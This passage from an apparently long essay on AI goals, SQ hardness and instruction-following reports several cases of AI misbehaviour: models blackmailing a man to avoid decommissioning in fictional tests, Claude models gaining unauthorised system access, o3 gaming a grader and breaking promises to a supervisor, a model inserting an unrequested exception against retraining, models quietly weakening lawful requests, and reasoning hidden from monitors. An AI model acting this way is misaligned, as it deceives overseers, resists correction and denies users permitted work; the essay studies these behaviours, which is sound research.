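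Examples can also be ambiguous. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 saw examples that fitted both a simple Boolean rule and a more complex one. On a new case where the two rules gave different answers, GPT-4 followed the simple one. It used the complex rule when the examples ruled out the simple one. This preference for simplicity helps when the person has a simple rule in mind, but it doesn't help a model choose among ten-switch parities, because they are all equally simple. About 16 million of these parities still fit after 20 labelled settings.

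### Guessing the kind of rule

An agent that can run code can do much better with examples, but only if it guesses the right family of rules and that family has an efficient learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination for parities. A wrong guess is easy to detect. For example, if the labels on 200 settings don't come from a parity, elimination will almost certainly find no solution, because about 100 extra equations would all have to hold by chance. The agent can then try another family.

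GPT-5-Thinking's records of its own searches follow this pattern. In one of Singhal and colleagues' tasks, a fixed formula first replaces each bit with a new one that depends on the old bit and its two neighbours. The label is the parity of the new string. The model tried some simple parities and then a general parity rule, which failed because the formula isn't linear. It then tested features such as the bits at the ends and the number of places where the string changes from 0 to 1, and found a combination that fitted every example. The rule does reduce to checking whether the sum of the last bit and the number of changes from 0 to 1 is odd. The chosen program scored 50.1% when the model had 100 examples and 100% when it had 200.

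The same approach failed when the label was the parity of the bits in a setting's SHA-256 hash. Programs from GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both with tools, scored 50.1% and 50.3%. A one- or two-line program can compute these labels, and 200 examples would be more than enough to confirm that it is the right one. But the labels look random, so nothing in them suggests this program. The agent would have to think of it for some other reason, such as a mention of SHA-256 in the panel's manual.

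### Consulting a person or process

If the engineer can judge any setting the agent shows her, the agent can identify the ten switches in 101 trials, just as it could by operating the panel itself. It can also reach the goal without identifying them, by flipping one switch after another whenever the state is wrong until she approves. This takes about nine flips on average and at most 91. This method also works for rules that nobody could learn from examples. For instance, if the engineer's verdict depended on a hash of the setting, each flip would have about an even chance of success.

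The pump in the manual could serve the same purpose as the engineer. The agent needs a reliable verdict on the cases it meets. A person may be busy, make mistakes, or have no settled opinion about a strange case, and some actions are too dangerous to try before asking. In those situations the agent has to generalize from the answers it already has.

The agent also has to ask useful questions. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) tested 12 models on a version of the Wason 2-4-6 task, in which a player tries to work out a hidden rule by proposing cases and learning whether each one fits. Models that tried to disprove their guesses did consistently better than those that looked for confirmation, but no model came close to optimal play. On the panel, a confirming question wastes the engineer's time, since an agent that believes switch 17 matters learns most from flipping switch 17 alone.

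### Whether human values could be SQ-hard

Many of the goals people care about most resemble "zorp" in being hard to put into words. People can often recognise cruelty or unfairness in a particular case, but philosophers have argued for centuries over how to define them. If nobody can state these concepts, premise 2 fails for them. If they are also SQ-hard functions of what a model observes, the model won't learn them by gradient descent on labelled cases either.

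But a concept can be hard to state without being SQ-hard. Suppose fairness depended on a weighted vote of 50 considerations, with weights that nobody could write down. Each consideration would still shift the verdict slightly on its own, so its effect would show up in averages over labelled cases.

One reply to the objection is that people learn moral concepts from few examples, so these concepts are unlikely to resemble parities. The small number of examples doesn't establish this by itself, because in principle 54 random examples identify the panel's rule, and ten well-chosen ones are enough. Parents also choose their examples, often contrasting two cases that differ in a single respect, such as taking a toy with and without permission, which is how an agent would test one switch.

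How people learn a concept is better evidence of whether gradient descent can learn it than how many examples they need. Children don't learn moral concepts by solving systems of equations, and even a partial grasp of one is useful. The crude rule "don't hurt people", for example, agrees with a large share of ordinary moral verdicts. With a parity, a nearly right rule is no better than a guess. If people learn a concept by gradually correcting crude rules, a nearly right rule must do better than a guess, and gradient descent can use the same signal.

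Experiments on how people infer rules fit this picture. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), people saw three examples of a puzzle and had to apply the same rule to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule was to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most common wrong answer coloured the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. People who made this mistake had apparently settled on a simple visible feature that explained most of what they saw. This strategy works well for concepts where a partial match is informative, but it doesn't work for parities.

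People are also better at this than AI models. In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a set of text games, players had to work out from past episodes which weapon defeats which guardian. People did 13% better than the strongest model at carrying out the tasks and 30% better at stating the rule. But this evidence is indirect, because both studies used rules that can be written down and neither tested moral concepts.

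Training language models provides more direct evidence. Cheng and Cotterell note that developers now routinely train models on people's judgements of which responses are better, and that these judgements carry information that text alone lacks. If the judgements were like parities of everything the model could detect, gradient descent would get almost no signal from them. Models do learn from them, so at least a large part of what people approve of isn't SQ-hard for a pretrained network. However, some of that part may involve easy matters such as tone and clarity rather than morality.

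A model can also do well on most cases while failing on a few that are hard to learn. Suppose that people's verdicts followed a learnable rule in 99% of cases and something like a hidden parity in the other 1%. A trained model would guess right on half of that 1%, so it would score 99.5%, and people could easily think it was finished. An agent that searched widely for actions the model rated highly might then encounter the exceptional cases far more than 1% of the time. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help with those cases, but the agent could still ask someone if it could tell that a case was unusual.

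## Whether pursuing a described goal amounts to having it

Suppose the engineer tells the agent on Monday to keep the panel in a good state and on Tuesday to keep it in a bad one, and the agent does both jobs equally well. Premise 3 of the relocation argument requires this flexibility, but a critic can object that such an agent never wanted good states for their own sake. On this view, it wanted them because of the instruction, and the only thing it pursued on both days was following instructions.

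The objection depends on the difference between a final goal and a derived goal, which an agent pursues only because it serves some other goal. If an agent gets all its goals through the instruction interpreter $U$, they all derive from a single disposition to pursue whatever goal is described, so training has instilled one final goal rather than 17 trillion. The critic can accept that $U$ is learnable, and that the agent's behaviour is therefore flexible, without accepting that developers can train in any final goal they like.

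Like SQ hardness, the objection challenges the practical claim about training, not the orthogonality thesis itself. Arbital acknowledges that some designs suit only some goals. One example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical design whose goals can concern only functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. Instruction-trained agents might be similarly limited to one kind of final goal.

### When the two kinds of goal lead to different behaviour

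An agent that follows an instruction to keep the panel in a good state and one that wants good states for their own sake may behave identically for months. If the engineer then changes the instruction, the first agent switches to the new goal, but the second has a reason to resist. Bostrom explains that if it stopped wanting good states, there would be fewer of them in future. This reasoning doesn't protect subgoals, which an agent revises whenever it learns of a better way to reach its final goal. Bostrom also lists exceptions, such as an agent that changes a final goal so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. Resistance to change is therefore evidence of a final goal, but not proof.

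Refusals also show that the models people use today are not the pure instruction followers that the objection describes. An agent whose only final goal was to follow instructions would never refuse a clear instruction it could carry out. Current models refuse some, and AlShikh found that several of them quietly weaken lawful business requests. Training has given them other priorities, though not necessarily the ones their developers intended.

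Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes such a conflict. He was using Claude Opus 5.5 to generate training documents that would make a model's willingness to accept correction seem natural "even in extreme cases". Claude added an exception he had not asked for, which let a model decline to carry out a change it finds abhorrent. The trained model then never consented to objectionable retraining, although the method worked for the other beliefs he tried to instil. This is one user's experience, and the exception may have been a careless mistake rather than a sign of Claude's values.

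Descriptions also don't cover every case. If switch 12 jams halfway, the instruction doesn't settle whether it counts as on. An agent that wanted good states would try to find out which position keeps the pump running. An instructed agent might ask the engineer, guess or stop, depending on what else it has learned.

### Danger while the instruction stands

One reply to the objection is that the difference doesn't matter as long as the instruction stands. Both agents flip the same switches and have the same reasons to seek whatever helps them do so. Bostrom argues that agents with any of a wide range of final goals have a reason to stay in operation, because this lets them act to achieve those goals. The argument works just as well for a derived goal, since an agent told to keep the panel in a good state all year will fail if someone turns the agent off in March.

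*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which models behave this way. Each test puts the model in a fictional situation with a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the model's goal is to serve American interests, and it learns that a man named Kyle is about to decommission it and is having an affair. Models that chose to blackmail him often reasoned that decommissioning would stop them from serving the goal. The goal was part of the scenario, but it led to the kind of self-protection that Bostrom expects from an agent with a final goal.

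Similar behaviour has occurred outside fiction. In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests that ran without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies two alignment issues behind these incidents and a related one, including a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

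The reply is therefore right that a derived goal can be dangerous. But people can usually withdraw an instruction, and whether this makes the agent safe depends on what training instilled. Training might dispose an agent to carry out whatever instruction currently applies, or to complete every instruction it has ever received. The second kind of agent has a reason to stop the engineer from withdrawing her instruction, even though its goal for the panel is derived, and nobody could tell which kind it was until she tried to withdraw it.

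### A prompt that nobody can change

Another reply is that a permanent instruction works like a built-in goal. If a manufacturer sealed the model and its prompt into one machine, a buyer would see a machine that keeps the panel in a good state, and could not tell from its behaviour whether the rule was in the prompt or the weights. Bostrom suggests that an agent may need to integrate a goal with its decision-making in order to have it. A description that the agent consults before every choice seems to meet this condition.

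A machine's goal is easier to identify if the machine can edit its own prompt. If the prompt contains a rule to bring about good states, a machine that had this goal would leave the rule alone, because deleting it would lead to fewer good states. A machine whose only goal was to comply with its prompt could replace the rule with "do nothing" and comply perfectly. So a permanent prompt works like a built-in goal only if the weights already contain the right disposition towards it.

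Prompts don't completely control the behaviour of present models, either. Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time, and warn that the changes in behaviour can be subtle. Training can also leave a model with a competing aim. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the input indicated that a grader, the automatic process that scores a model's outputs, would reward even numbers. The model understood the request, reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

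### Training an agent to adopt a description

The third reply is that developers can train the agent to adopt one described goal as its own. The agent already understands the description, so it doesn't have to learn the goal from examples. It only has to learn which of the goals it understands to pursue without being told to.

This can require learning very little. Suppose every training document lists the same ten switches, using 20 digits in total, and states that the system keeps an odd number of them on. An SQ learner could ask how often the first digit is 1, how often it is 2, and so on, then do the same for the other digits. It would have the whole list after at most 200 queries. SQ hardness does not prevent a model from memorising a description, and Cook and colleagues have shown that models can act on instructions they have met only in training.

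But the training data have to reveal the description. Even if the model already understands every ten-switch description, gradient descent can't use labels on random settings to find the right one. The same problem can arise less obviously, since developers might run the agent with the rule in its prompt, then train the model on the saved answers without the prompt. The model can learn the rule if the saved text includes reasoning that names the ten switches, but if the text includes only the verdicts "good" and "bad", the model again has to infer the hidden parity from labels.

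Most goals that developers care about are easier to pick out than a ten-switch rule. Suppose a pretrained model has 1,000 plausible goals to choose from, and each wrong one recommends the right action in half of all cases. After 17 random cases, the chance that at least one wrong goal still fits is below 1%. The model could check 1,000 candidates one by one, and the SQ bound rules out nothing with that many functions and a tolerance of 0.01.

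A harder problem arises when a wrong goal leads to the right action in every training case. "Do what the grader rewards" is such a goal whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. No number of further cases of this kind can rule it out, because they fit both it and the intended goal. SQ hardness is a different problem, in which the data identify the rule but it is hard to find.

The third reply therefore works only if the description guides the model's choices when it isn't in the prompt, which takes more than being able to recite it. The model also has to pursue the described goal as its own aim, rather than treat it as a fact about what somebody else wants, and keep that aim through any later training.

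### Goals that rewards convey

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper by Højmark and colleagues, includes a test of this kind of training. The researchers told gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to act on behalf of users, OpenAI's leadership or the grader. They kept the attempts in which it complied, removed the instruction, and had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing the chosen party seemed like its own goal. They then trained on the results to produce three models, one for each party.

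The researchers trained two copies of each model on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, to check whose wishes it followed. In one set of documents, the grader preferred one way of writing Python code and users preferred another. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. On short programming tasks, the model trained to please the grader used a given style 81 percentage points more often when the grader, rather than users, preferred it. The model trained to please users followed users' preferences on these tasks, but on three other sets of tasks it slightly favoured the grader's on average. Højmark and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the original model already favoured the grader, and that more varied training might have fixed it. So training did make the models favour a particular party, but their existing dispositions could weaken this effect.

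The researchers then used the same method on four versions of o3, saved at different points in a long run of reinforcement learning without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during the run. Its choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed little.

They also tested whether beliefs about the grader affected honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish its task only by using it. The documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as wanting opposite things:

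| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the model had learned two descriptions of what someone wanted, from similar amounts of text. The late version mostly acted on the description of what the grader wanted. Understanding a description was not enough to make the model act on it, and earlier rewards had a large effect on which one it followed. Like the instruction interpreter, the habit of working out what the grader wants is a general skill that serves many tasks.

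The experiment doesn't establish that grader approval was the late model's final goal. A model might seek approval to avoid modification and so protect some other goal, and Højmark and colleagues say their measure cannot distinguish seeking approval for its own sake from seeking it for this reason. The increase was also weaker on some kinds of task. But training designed to encourage cheating on tests had a similar effect on gpt-oss-120b, raising the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

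### Documents and reasons compared with cases

Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have and warns that Claude's behaviour might not always fit that description. Kutasov and colleagues tested several ways of teaching a model to behave as the document describes. They measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in fictional dilemmas.

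Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well. This reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then added instructions about ethics to the prompt when generating the examples, and removed them before training. The new examples included more reasoning about why the AI should behave well, and the rate fell to about 3%. With about 85 million tokens of such examples, it fell to about 1%.

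Training on a different set of conversations achieved the same result with only 3 million tokens. In these, a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice in line with the constitution. Without the step in which a model rewrote the advice to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of safety tests than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the evaluation.

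Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, without giving it any dilemmas to practise on. None of the documents were specifically about blackmail, but the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment with a smaller model, the benefits lasted through further reinforcement learning. These results support the third reply, because a description shaped behaviour in situations it did not mention. According to a summary on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teaching models the content of a constitution also improves how they generalise from later alignment training.

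However, the models had not fully adopted the description as their own. They answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved badly much more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that in situations their safety training doesn't cover, models fall back on how pretraining has led them to expect an AI in a story to behave. So a model can learn a description of a character without always acting as that character.

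The comparison also doesn't directly test descriptions against rewards, because most of the training on cases had the model imitate good responses. The researchers do report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. They don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating.

Later experience at the same company has been less encouraging. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, alignment training often generalises poorly, and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, which came from older models and a few kinds of dilemma, but it makes those results weak evidence that a description will govern a model's behaviour in every context.

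Developers may also find it harder to check what a model is pursuing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model worked out what its grader would reward without writing that reasoning out, its chain of thought could look the same as that of a model that had adopted the described goal.
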